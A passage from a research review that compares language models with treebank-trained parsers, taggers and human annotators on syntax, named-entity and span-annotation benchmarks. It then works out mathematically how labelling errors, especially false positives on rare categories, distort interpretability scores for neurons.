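*Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 1,918 inputs from a treebank of Standard and Classical Arabic. Each prompt included the ten training sentences most similar in spelling to the test sentence, with their gold parses. Gemini's labelled attachment score (LAS) was 88.2, compared with 87.5 for CamelParser2.0, a supervised Arabic parser.

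Gemini's lead came from a rule in the parser's software. CamelParser2.0 outputs exactly one root, the word at the top of the tree, but 545 of the test inputs have several roots in the gold annotation. Adel and colleagues kept the trained parser and changed only this rule to make CamelParser2.1, which scored 89.3 and overtook Gemini. The improvement came entirely from words attached to the root.

The choice of examples affected scores a lot, especially for weaker models. On the development set (annotated text for comparing settings before the final test), the open model Qwen3-Next-80B scored 28.9 without examples, 34.2 with the ten least similar examples, 62.2 with ten random ones, and 74.0 with the ten most similar. Over the whole test set, the prompts used about two-thirds of the training sentences, so this method also needs a large treebank. Running Gemini on the study's test sets cost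 more than $200 and was at least 1,000 times slower than running the Arabic tools, which are free.

The newest models in any of these comparisons are Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues, 2026) tests both on short travel sentences in Standard Arabic and the dialects of Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis. With ten retrieved examples, Gemini scored 85.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.9, while a supervised parser trained on this treebank and four others scored 87.5. Trained only on the new treebank's 4,200 training sentences, the parser scored 86.3 on the development set, one point below Gemini with examples from the same sentences. A prompted model may therefore be a good choice when only a small treebank exists.

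One bias in this test favours the parser. The annotators produced the dialect trees by correcting the output of a similar parser, so any mistakes they missed would tend to be ones that parsers make. They did change a lot, however, since the uncorrected output had an LAS of only 77.6 against the corrected trees.

Results for nine African languages are less encouraging. The treebanks in *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) have only 464 to 1,491 sentences per language, but Stanza, trained on them, still beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 18 points. Gemini's prompts contained five randomly chosen examples, which may have helped less than ten examples similar to the sentence being labelled.

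| Benchmark | Prompted model | LAS without examples | LAS with examples | Treebank-trained tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Afridi and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-72B | 62.9 | 73.2 (three) | 88.0 |
| Standard and Classical Arabic (Adel and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 | 88.2 (ten) | 89.3 |
| Arabic dialects and Standard Arabic (Abo Mokh and colleagues) | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.0 (development set) | 85.7 (ten) | 87.5 |
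| Nine African languages (Buzaaba and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.4 | 59.2 (five) | 77.5 |

The Arabic results suggest that the English gap is partly due to the choice of models. On the Standard and Classical Arabic test set, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 73.8 with ten examples, 14 points below Gemini 3 Flash with the same examples. The open models in the English test are in a similar class to Qwen3-Next-80B, so a 2026 frontier model would probably come much closer to Stanza on English than they did.

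### Fine-tuning a language model on a treebank

Language models can also beat older parsers after fine-tuning on a treebank. In *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025) fine-tuned several models to produce a plain table with one row per word. With the best prompt, the model writes a table of words and parts of speech, repeats it with the heads added, then repeats it again with the relations added.

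On English, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.4 when it produced everything in one step and 93.5 in three steps. UDPipe 2.0, a treebank-trained parser, scored 91.5. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, did best of all with 94.1, and fine-tuned models had the highest LAS in all 17 languages tested. (These scores are not directly comparable with those of Afridi and colleagues, who required the exact subtype of each relation.)

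For interpretability research, a language model fine-tuned on a treebank is best treated as a more accurate treebank-trained tool, like spaCy's RoBERTa-based pipeline, because its categories still come from the treebank. The fine-tuned models also got worse at other tasks, so a researcher could not rely on one to also apply labels such as "refers to a place in Japan".

They also do worse on unfamiliar text. When Matsuda and colleagues trained one model on all 17 languages and tested it on ten other treebanks, its LAS was 82.1 on Swedish but 55.2 on Hindi and 53.5 on Turkish. *Extending omnes flores for the EvaLatin 2026 Dependency Parsing Tasks* (2026) describes a fine-tuned parser for Latin. Adding part-of-speech tags to the parser's input raised its LAS by 0.5 to 1 point on prose but lowered it by 5 points on poetry.

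A large language model is not always a better parser than a smaller network. Buzaaba and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on their African-language treebanks, which raised its labelled attachment score (LAS) from 33.9 with five examples to 58.0. Stanza, which uses a much smaller network, scored 77.5.

### Phrase structure

Phrase-structure parsers get an F1 score over phrases. A predicted phrase counts as correct if it begins and ends at the right words and has the right label, such as NP. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) cites an F1 of 95 on the Penn Treebank for a supervised parser from 2018.

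Results for prompted models are fewer and older. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 parsed poorly in all five kinds of text tested and sometimes returned invalid trees. Supervised methods averaged 87 to 88.5 on the same benchmark.

Part of the difficulty is copying, since the model has to reproduce the sentence inside nested brackets. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) describes a method that detects missing or altered words and asks the model to try again, with a hint about what went wrong. The method's F1 was about 83 in one set of runs. A parser is therefore still safer for checking a hypothesis such as "fires on the last word of a noun phrase", at least until someone tests current models. A researcher could also ask a model for the noun phrases alone, but these studies didn't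 measure that.

### Parts of speech

Prompted models come closer to the tools on simple part-of-speech tags than on parsing, which is harder. On the nine African languages, Gemini 3.1 Pro tagged 86.7% of words correctly when given five examples, compared with 88.4% for Stanza. On labelled attachments, it trailed Stanza by 18.3 points.

The gap is wider when a label combines many decisions. Adel and colleagues had models predict 14 features for each Arabic word, including gender, number and case. When each feature was scored separately, Gemini 3 Flash had an average F1 of 98.5, close to the 99.6 of CAMeL Tools, a supervised tagger. But it got all 14 right for only 86.6% of words, compared with 96.3% for CAMeL Tools. Most hypotheses about neurons need only one or two of these features, so the separate scores are more relevant.

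Coppola ran a much smaller test on 25 English sentences. GPT-4o-mini tagged 89.6% of 436 words correctly when it produced tags as part of a full parse, and 91.1% of 202 words when the prompt requested only tags. Another table in the same article attributes the 89.6% to GPT-4o. The samples are too small to tell which prompt was better, because the 95% margins of error are about 3 and 4 points if words are treated as independent.

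After inspecting the errors, Coppola argues that many were "arguably correct" and that the gold labels reflected an annotation convention. Coppola therefore considers models with good instructions "effectively flawless" at tagging. The article doesn't count such cases, so readers can't check the claim directly. The model made about 45 errors in the full-parse test. The Stanford parser, which learned the conventions from a treebank, scored 97.8%, equivalent to about 10 errors in 436 words. About 35 of the model's errors would have to be matters of convention just for it to match the parser.

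### Telling a different convention from a mistake

Arabic provides better evidence of convention errors. The word for "students", *talaba*, is feminine singular in form but masculine plural in function. The gold labels record the form, while Gemini 3 Flash often gave the function. Many Arabic words have no visible case ending, and the treebank marks their case as "undefined". Gemini labelled case correctly on 72.6% of these words, compared with 94.4% for CAMeL Tools. On all other words, both systems' accuracy on case was between 98% and 99%.

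Relation names show the same pattern in the African treebanks. Without examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave the correct label to a possessive construction or a serial verb (a string of verbs acting together), even though it found the right head for 65% of the possessives and 46% of the serial verbs. It used broader labels instead, such as "modifier" and "object". Other errors were structural. In Naija, or Nigerian Pidgin, it flattened chains of auxiliary verbs that should have been nested. Across the nine languages, it found the right head for only 39% of auxiliary relations.

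Three checks would help to separate the two kinds of error:

- **Blind review.** A linguist sees the sentence, the annotation guidelines and both labels, without knowing which is the gold one, and decides whether each label is defensible. The same review should cover the supervised tool's errors, since some of those may be defensible too.
- **A substitution rule.** A different convention should affect the same word or construction every time, as with GPT-4o's treatment of French "pas". A rule written from half of the disagreements should then remove most of the same kind in the other half. Some real mistakes are just as regular, so this check can't replace the review.
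- **Stating the convention.** If the prompt explains or demonstrates the treebank's rule, disagreements about convention should mostly disappear.

Giving models labelled examples has had mixed results. With gpt-oss and Qwen, retrieving examples by part of speech instead of meaning improved the LAS for English possessives by 14 and 23 points, which fits the idea that the models needed to see how UD labels them. But five random examples raised Gemini's score on possessives in African languages only from 0 to 7.5%, perhaps because they contained too few possessives. If a retrieved example is very similar to the sentence being labelled, the model may copy the answer without learning a general rule.

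Human annotators disagree about conventions as well. Two Yorùbá annotators working independently gave the same tag to 82.0% of words in a sample of 110 sentences. Stanza's tags matched the final Yorùbá labels, which the team settled by discussion, for 91.3% of words in the test set. A tool can therefore score highly partly by learning how one team resolved its disputed cases.

Differences in convention, as with "pas", can still spoil a test of a neuron, but a researcher who knows about them can state the rule in the prompt or change the labels afterwards.

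### Public treebanks and ready-made word lists

Most of the treebanks in these tests are public, so a model may have seen the test sentences and their annotations during training. Several checks found little sign of this for syntax. Ezquerro and colleagues collected news articles published after the models' training and used a supervised parser's output as the reference. Most scores fell on these articles, including those of all but one of the blind rules. Llama 3.1 70B still beat the best rule by a similar margin.

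Matsuda and colleagues reasoned that a model that had memorised the trees would do well from the start of fine-tuning and gain little from being trained on the test set. Accuracy on heads and relations rose gradually, and adding the test set to the training data raised the labelled attachment score by 2.3 to 5.2 points. Part-of-speech accuracy was high almost immediately, so they suspect that the models had already been trained on tagging data. This could also come from general knowledge of grammar.

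The new Arabic treebank provides another check for memorisation, because it combines Standard Arabic trees that were already public with new dialect trees. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 86.4 on the public trees and 85.5 on the new ones. If it had memorised the public trees, the difference would probably be larger.

All systems score higher with gold tokenization than on raw text, and it helps prompted models most when they have no examples. When Adel and colleagues supplied raw Arabic text instead, Gemini 3 Flash's LAS fell by 9.9 points without examples and by 2.9 with ten, while CamelParser2.1's fell by 3.3. Gemini sometimes inserted words that were not in the input, including English and Chinese ones. These insertions made up 56% of its tokenization errors in a sample of 500 sentences. An interpretability researcher can avoid much of this problem by splitting the text with an ordinary tokenizer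 and giving the model a numbered list of tokens, though these will not always match a treebank's.

A more basic limit is that these benchmarks require a full set of tags or a complete parse, while a hypothesis label needs only one decision. Coppola's article tests one such decision on 20 sentences in which a prepositional phrase could attach to either of two words. GPT-4 chose the intended attachment in 19, and the Stanford parser in 10. GPT-4 also judged whether finished parses were correct, and was right half the time without a hint in the prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt pointed to the ambiguous phrase. Twenty hand-picked sentences can't establish a general advantage, but they suggest that a prompted model's LAS may understate how well it would label a single, clearly defined category.

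## Accuracy on entities, meanings and unusual texts, measured against human annotators

The main reason to prompt a language model is coverage, which treebank scores don't measure. A prompt can define categories that no tagger has, such as "place in Japan", and it can be used on chat logs or old letters that no treebank resembles. By this argument, a prompted model only has to be accurate enough on the categories and texts that Stanza can't handle, even if Stanza is better at newspaper grammar.

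Treebanks can't test this, so researchers compare models' labels with those of human annotators. The results range from expert level to almost no agreement. Models do best when the category has a precise definition and someone has already marked the word to be judged. (A model may also return labels for a category that someone has made up, so getting labels back is no sign that the category is real.)

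### Named entities in news and specialist text

Ordinary tools also label named entities, so language models can be compared with them directly. The usual tool is a trained encoder, a network such as BERT that processes the whole sentence at once and learns from annotated examples to label every word. Most studies count an entity as correct only if its type and both boundaries match the gold label.

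On CoNLL-2003, a collection of English news with four entity types, trained encoders score between 91.7 and 93.6, according to figures Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) collected in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*. In *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested prompted models on the same collection with up to 500 labelled sentences in the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, scored 62.4 with no examples, 84.8 with 100 and 90.5 with 500. With 500 examples, it beat their own BERT model, which scored 87.9 after training on 14,041 sentences, but scored below the encoders that Zhan and colleagues list.

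Other studies used less familiar material. *IntLawNER* (2026) covers international law, and *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) covers Marathi, an Indian language. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (Han, Yagahara and colleagues, 2026) uses medical case reports annotated with 113 categories. The first two rows of the table show Qwen2.5-72B, and the other rows show the best prompted model in each comparison. Scoring rules differ between rows, and the Japanese scores include credit for partial matches.

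| Text | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, with examples | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 62.4 | 90.5 (500) | 87.9 |
| English social media | 37.5 | 55.3 (500) | 50.3 |
| International law | 79.3 | 87.3 (five) | 84.9 |
| Marathi | 69 | not tested | 91 |
| Japanese case reports | 33.7 | not tested | 84.1 |

Every model prompted without examples scores lower than the encoder, by about 6 points on legal texts and 50 on the Japanese reports. German results are also low. In *NER-D* (2026), models without examples averaged between 43.0 and 50.7 across several kinds of text, and GPT-5.4 mini did no better than Gemma 4 12B, a small open model.

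Examples close most of the gap where researchers have tried them. Researchers studying a new category are unlikely to have 500 labelled sentences, but they could realistically label 100 by hand. Zhang and colleagues tested this in five specialist fields, including music and politics. They put 100 labelled sentences in the prompt, had DeepSeek-V3 label 2,000 more, and trained BERT on the result. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 79.4 when it labelled the test sentences directly, and the BERT model trained on its labels scored over 5 points higher. Part of the improvement came from having DeepSeek-V3 recheck the half of the sentences it was least confident about, with separate prompts for spurious entities, missing entities and wrong types.

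The law results also support the case for coverage. The trained encoders did worst on rare labels such as "soft law" (non-binding rules), for which they had seen few examples. Claude Opus 4.6 and other models prompted with five examples did better on these labels.

The Japanese reports were an extreme test because the prompt listed 109 label names at once and the test sentences contained about 35 entity mentions each on average. After Han and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on 1,672 sentences, all those with at least 13 billion parameters beat both encoders, scoring between 88.2 and 91.4. The models could therefore do the task once they had learned the annotation scheme. Raising these models' limit on reply length from 900 tokens to between 2,600 and 4,096 added 5 to 9 points, because the lower limit cut replies off before the list was complete. Most interpretability hypotheses involve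 one category at a time, which is a much easier task.

### Boundary rules and type definitions

A model may score low because it overlooked names or because it applied different rules from the annotators. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) sorts disagreements into label mismatches (overlapping spans with different types), boundary mismatches (the same type but a different start or end), missed entities and spurious ones.

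Exact-match scoring penalises a boundary mismatch at least as heavily as a complete miss. If the gold entity is "Jocelyn Angloma" and the model marks "defender Jocelyn Angloma", the scorer counts one missed entity and one spurious one, so the F1 is 0. If the same answer is used to label each word for the hypothesis "part of a person's name", it gets both words of the name right and adds one false positive, so the F1 over words is 0.8.

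Other boundary errors are more serious. One corpus of disease names treats "Saethre-Chotzen, Crouzon, and Pfeiffer syndromes" as a single mention of several diseases. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), the model marked only "Pfeiffer syndromes", which would give the other two disease names a 0. The model also tended to skip disease names that modify another noun, as in "breast cancer families", although the guidelines have a category for them.

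Type definitions can be just as arbitrary. CoNLL-2003 labels adjectives derived from names as "miscellaneous", including "Permian" in "Permian cash prices". Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this corpus, and it still labelled "Permian" as a location. Wrong types made up 38.2% of its errors, compared with 29.0% for a trained encoder. The encoder's most common error was missing an entity (45.5% of its errors, compared with 13.7% for Llama). Zhan and colleagues suggest that what the language model learned about a name before fine-tuning conflicts with the corpus's rules.

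For a researcher testing whether a neuron fires on places, Llama's answer may be the better one. Entity scores can therefore understate how useful a model is for testing a hypothesis that doesn't follow the corpus's conventions. Where the prompt leaves a category undefined, a model uses its own definition. Examples probably raise scores so much partly because they show the model which cases the annotators included in each category.

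Many errors don't come from definitions, though. *A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2025) found that omissions and partial overlaps accounted for 72.3% of errors on social media text. The mix of errors also depends on the prompt. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compares several ways of labelling the same text with language models. On a sample of CoNLL news, F1 ranged from 75.1 to 85.0, and some prompts produced far more wrong entity types than others. On OntoNotes, the corpus behind spaCy's English pipelines, F1 ranged from 60.7 to 70.8, while spaCy's transformer pipeline scores 90.2 on text from the same corpus. The trained tool is still the better choice for people, companies and dates in ordinary English.

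### Translation errors, factual errors and propaganda

Some hypotheses involve judgement, for example that a component responds to false statements or to persuasive language. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human annotators on three tasks of this kind. The models had to mark the span and category of each mistake in short texts generated from weather, phone and football data, each translation error in nine languages, and each use of 18 propaganda techniques in news articles.

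The models' agreement with human annotators was low, although Kasner and colleagues describe it as moderate. On the generated texts, DeepSeek-R1's F1 for character overlap was 0.23. Human annotators also agreed poorly with each other on these texts, and three of the models mostly matched or exceeded that level of agreement. On propaganda, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.31 and the best model's agreement with them was 0.16, on a measure that compares the positions and categories of spans and equals 1 for a perfect match.

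Since the models and the crowdworkers could both be wrong, the team also judged individual annotations. They rated 49.5% of 216 model annotations correct, and 45.3% of 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, so the error rates were similar. This comparison is only approximate, because half of the model annotations came from the propaganda task, which was hard for every model, while all the human ones came from the generated texts. Most annotations also had only one judge.

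Models and crowdworkers often marked different things, even when their annotations were correct. The model annotations that the team had rated as correct overlapped with the crowdworkers' annotations by only 24%, or 51% if the category was ignored. Each annotator, human or machine, seems to find some of the errors and miss others. In a neuron test, every missed error would be wrongly labelled zero. Combining several annotators' positive labels would recover some of the missed errors but also add more false positives.

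Removing the detailed annotation guidelines from the prompt lowered F1 on a small development set from 0.20 to 0.11 for Llama 3.3 and from 0.25 to 0.20 for DeepSeek-R1. Adding five examples to the original prompt raised Llama's F1 to 0.25 but lowered DeepSeek-R1's to 0.21. Annotating 1,000 generated texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

A larger study of translation errors is less favourable to the models. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four models mark errors in texts that at least two people had already annotated. The table compares agreement between two people with agreement between a model and a person. In the category rows, which use the 2023 data, two annotators count as agreeing only if they chose the same category.

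| F1 for overlapping spans | Two people | Model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, 2023 data | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Any error, 2025 data | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |

On spans, people agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, and the gap was wider for many of the less common categories. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. On overall quality scores, models sometimes agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. Three of the four did so for translations between two languages other than English, mostly because the human annotators agreed so little.

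Relying on written definitions is risky because models can ignore them. In one case, about 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. The prompt told the models to give a score of zero to any translation in the wrong language or variety. The human annotators did so, but the models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right.

### Nine tasks with marked targets

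Tichý and colleagues report much higher agreement with human annotators, in 293 runs of 48 models on nine tasks. They chose tasks that ordinary language tools don't handle reliably, so their benchmark is the most direct test of whether language models can label more than those tools can. They marked the word or phrase to be judged in every request, so the scores don't measure whether a model can find examples in running text. The table gives the best result for each task.

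| Task | Best accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of "like" in conversation | about 95% | experts, 98% |
| Types of adverbial *-ing* clause | about 98% | none |
| Modernising spelling, 1500–1650 | 98.0% | changing nothing, 74% |
| Correcting learners' prepositions | 93.6% | none |
| Parts of speech in letters, 1690–1784 | about 97% | CLAWS, an existing tagger, 94.3% |
| Identifying four Middle English nouns | over 99% | two people, 93% and 99% |
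| Dictionary forms of Old English words | 98.7% | other tools on other texts, 68–72% |
| Singular or plural in Old English | about 98% | a spaCy pipeline on a broader task, about 90% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 95.3% | none |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of many runs on the same test items. Weaker models could do far worse. Qwen3.8 27B, a small open model, got 61% on labelling the grammatical number of Old English nouns.

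The "like" task tests distinctions that no standard tagger makes. It separates "like" as a way of introducing speech ("she was like, no") from three other conversational uses, which organise what the speaker says, point forward to the next words, or point back at the previous ones. A fifth label covers ordinary uses such as the verb. The three-point gap between the best model and the experts amounts to three or four of the 115 examples, which is too few to show a reliable difference. Most errors were confusions between the conversational uses. Tichý and colleagues attribute this largely to transcripts with irregular punctuation, in which speakers talk over each other and clause boundaries are hard to see. Price was a poor guide to accuracy on this task, as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both did worse than the much cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash.

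One task was to tell apart *-ing* clauses like "speaking to reporters, she smiled", clauses with a preposition ("by removing the jacket") and clauses with their own subject ("with debris washing up"). The best run made six mistakes in 318 examples. The team found two errors and 15 arguable cases in the gold labels, so differences between the top models on this task may be mostly noise.

Some of the remaining errors broke explicit rules. The prompt for modernising spelling said to leave proper names alone, but the best model still changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter". In the preposition task, the models accepted phrases that the annotator did not, such as "I have been in Belfast". The original annotation had no detailed rule for such cases.

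### High accuracy and missed rare tags

In the eighteenth-century letters, the best models tagged about 97% of words correctly, but their macro F1 was about 87%. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each tag, so a tag that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs 500 times.

The test letters contain 5,681 words and punctuation marks, and 139 different tags. If a tag occurs once and the model misses it, accuracy falls by 0.02 percentage points and macro F1 by about 0.7. Eighteen such misses would lower macro F1 by 13 points but accuracy by only 0.3. The actual errors are not all on tags that occur once, but Tichý and colleagues also attribute the gap between the two scores mainly to rare tags.

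For an interpretability researcher testing a rare category, overall accuracy is a poor measure of a labeller. If one token in 10,000 refers to a place in Japan, a labeller that marks every token 0 is 99.99% accurate and finds none of them. The useful measures are precision (the share of tokens labelled 1 that belong to the category) and recall (the share of true examples that the labeller finds), calculated for that category alone. Neither can be estimated reliably if the test set has only two examples of the category.

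Examples helped with the rare tags. Tichý and colleagues tried two long prompts, one with the full tagging manual and one with a set of already tagged letters. Accuracy was about the same with both, but macro F1 was about 10% higher with the tagged letters.

### Repeatability and stated confidence

A parser gives the same labels each time it processes a text, but a prompted model may not. To measure repeatability, Tichý and colleagues ran models several times on the same items and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

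kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the "like" task, two runs that assigned the five labels at random, in the same proportions as the gold labels, would agree about 25% of the time. A kappa of 0.8 therefore means that two runs gave the same label to about 85% of the examples.

The team tested three models at temperatures from 0 to 2. A temperature of 0, often assumed to make output repeatable, did so only for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had a kappa of 1. From temperature 0 to 1, kappa was about 0.77 to 0.80 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro with reasoning switched on, and between 0.89 and 0.92 for GLM-5.1, another open model. At 1.5, GLM-5.1's kappa fell to 0.74 and 28 of its 345 replies failed, while every DeepSeek run failed completely. Most failures were malformed JSON.

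A model can give the same labels on every run and still be inaccurate. Flash-Lite was perfectly consistent at low temperatures, but its labels were less accurate than GLM-5.1's. Agreement between different models is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Models from the same family tended to give similar answers on the Old English nouns, so two Gemini models that agree may be making the same mistake.

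Researchers can also ask a model how confident it is in each label and send the doubtful ones to a person. This works if the stated confidence is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the labels given with 90% confidence are correct. Tichý and colleagues show one run in which confidence helped identify errors and another in which the model was overconfident throughout. Researchers therefore have to check calibration against gold labels for each model and task. Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each marked entity, which requires a model that provides them.

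### Checking answers against a dictionary

When a task has thousands of possible answers, a model may give one that isn't among them. For the Old English dictionary forms, Tichý and colleagues added a validator, an ordinary program that checks each answer against the headwords of an Old English dictionary. The validator accepts an answer that matches a headword of the right part of speech, allowing for a fixed set of spelling variants. Otherwise, it sends the model up to 30 headwords with similar spellings, and the model chooses again.

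The validator improved all 13 runs, with median gains of 6.5 points in accuracy and 20.5 in macro F1. Macro F1 rose more partly because each invented word had counted as an extra category with a score of zero.

The validator intervened in 3,418 of 36,998 answers. It corrected 2,715 wrong answers but made 220 correct ones wrong. Nearly all of these new errors came from asking the model to try again. Of the 2,855 answers that involved a retry, 2,155 became correct and 219 became wrong. In the other 563 cases, the program only standardised the spelling, which corrected 560 answers and made one wrong. Some gold answers, including *mann* ("person"), were missing from the dictionary. This probably explains some of the new errors, because the validator would reject these correct answers.

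For yes-or-no hypothesis labels, a similar check can be applied to the quoted words, since the label itself can't be looked up. For "place in Japan", a script could compare each quote with a list of Japanese place names and have the model reconsider any that aren't on it. Gaps in the list would again turn some correct answers into errors, so a researcher should count these as well as the errors the check fixes.

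### Treebank-trained tools away from their training text

The other argument for coverage is that parsers and taggers fail on unfamiliar text, and there is strong evidence for this. *Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) tested Stanza's Latin models on household inventories from Marseille, written between 1258 and 1446. *A Reproducible Universal Dependencies-Style Pipeline for Katharevousa Greek Parliamentary Text* (Mikros and Fitsilis, 2026) tested Greek parsers on parliamentary questions from 1976–77 in Katharevousa, a formal variety of Greek that mixes old grammar with modern official vocabulary. *CAIT* (Padovani, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested parsers on English conversations between children and adults. The table gives labelled attachment scores.

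| Text | Best ready-made parser | Best parser trained on similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Latin inventories | 62 | 92 |
| Greek parliamentary questions | 41.8 | 51.6 |
| English child–adult talk | 85.2 | 92.5 |

Most entries in the Latin inventories begin with "item" and list objects without a verb, but the parsers were trained on prose built around verbs. More than a third of the sentences tested also mix Latin with Occitan, the local language. The largest Latin treebank lacks 68% of the dictionary forms in these sentences. Part-of-speech tagging was less affected than parsing, but the best ready-made model got 15% of tags wrong. Choosing a model trained on texts of the same period or genre didn't reliably help, and a newer release of Stanza scored lower (54 instead of 62).

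The Greek figures are harder to interpret because a language model produced the reference labels and a program checked them only for formal errors. The low scores may partly reflect differences between that model's labelling patterns and the parsers' conventions.

Human annotators checked the English labels. Stanza lost accuracy on features of speech that are rare in writing, such as names used to address someone and bare lists like "purple blue green". spaCy's transformer pipeline scored only 61.5, but it uses a different annotation scheme, and errors in converting its output to Universal Dependencies probably explain part of the low score.

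None of these three studies tested a prompted model, so they show that a researcher shouldn't trust a standard parser on unusual text, but not that a prompt would do better. Another option is to retrain the parser. Pizzorno had an existing parser label batches of 200 sentences, corrected its output, retrained it, and repeated the cycle. After 33 hours of correction and 1,804 sentences, the parser tagged 98% of words correctly. This is practical for a single kind of text, but less so for a web corpus that mixes hundreds of kinds.

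Tichý and colleagues used the same eighteenth-century test letters as an earlier study of CLAWS, so the results can be compared directly. Over all 15 letters, the best prompted model scored about 3 points higher than CLAWS. On a poor woman's letter with very irregular spelling, the model tagged 96.3% of words correctly and CLAWS tagged 77.4%. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task scored 84.2% on that letter.

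## What labelling errors do to a test of a neuron

If a labeller is 97% accurate, the effect of the wrong 3% on a neuron's score depends on how common the category is and on whether the mistakes are related to what the neuron responds to. Unrelated mistakes lower the score by an amount that a researcher can calculate, but related mistakes can raise it and can make a wrong hypothesis look perfect.

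### Errors unrelated to the activation

For a yes-or-no label, the variance reduction that Gurnee and colleagues used equals the squared correlation between activation and label:

variance reduction = β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)² / var(v) = corr(v, y)²

Here v is the activation, y is the true label, β is the share of tokens in the category, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations inside and outside it.

Let z be the label that the labeller assigns. Let r be the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate, which is the share of tokens outside the category that get a 1. Suppose that among tokens with the same true label, the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the activation. For example, it misses strongly and weakly activating plural nouns equally often. The effect on the score then follows in three steps:

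1. The covariance of activation and true label is β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀).
2. Tokens in the category have a mean activation that is higher by m₁ − m₀, and their chance of being marked is higher by r − f. Nothing else connects v and z, so their covariance is β(1 − β)(m₁ − m₀)(r − f).
3. By the same reasoning, the covariance of y and z is β(1 − β)(r − f). Dividing each covariance by the two standard deviations gives corr(v, z) = corr(v, y) × corr(y, z).

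Squaring both sides gives the result:

observed variance reduction = true variance reduction × corr(y, z)²

corr(y, z)² = (r − f)² β(1 − β) / [q(1 − q)], where q = βr + (1 − β)f

The quantity q is the share of tokens that the labeller marks.

The plural-noun neuron from the first section had a true score of 0.53 when 10% of tokens were plural nouns. Suppose a labeller finds 90% of the plural nouns and leaves 98% of other tokens unmarked. It marks 10.8% of all tokens, and its squared correlation with the true labels is 0.72. The observed score is therefore 0.53 × 0.72, or about 0.38.

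For any one hypothesis, this factor is the same for every neuron, so the neurons stay in the right order. The factor can differ between hypotheses, so the hypotheses for one neuron may end up in the wrong order. If the same neuron has a true score of 0.45 for another category, and the labeller marks that category almost perfectly, it will look like the better explanation.

### Why rare categories suffer most

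The table applies the same labeller (r = 0.9, f = 0.02) to categories of different sizes.

| Share of tokens in the category | Accuracy | Precision | Share of the true score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% | 83% | 72% |
| 1% | 97.9% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

In 10,000 tokens with 100 plural nouns, the labeller finds 90 of the nouns but also wrongly marks 198 of the other 9,900 tokens as plural nouns. Only 31% of its positive labels are correct. The example neuron's score falls from 0.13 to 0.04, even though the labeller's accuracy rises slightly.

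False positives cause most of this loss. At 1%, finding every plural noun would raise the share of the score kept from 27% to only 33%, while removing the false positives would raise it to 90%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about estimating how common a rare category is. The relative error of the estimate is f/β − (1 − r + f), so the false positive rate matters most when β is small. Here the labeller marks 2.9 times as many tokens as the category contains.

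For rare categories, the share kept is roughly precision times recall (0.31 × 0.9 = 0.28). Precision must be measured on text in which the category is as rare as in the corpus. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, this labeller's precision would be 98% instead of 31%.

Human labellers have the same problem. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of neurons in image models and found that crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time, even on clear categories such as "lizard". For a category that covers one image in 1,000, workers with that error rate would apply the label to about 150 wrong images for every right one.

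The team therefore combined several workers' answers using Bayes' rule. If 1% of images belong to the category, an image with one positive answer has a 6% chance of belonging to it, an image with two has a 31% chance, and an image with three has a 75% chance. This calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and repeated runs of the same prompted model probably don't.

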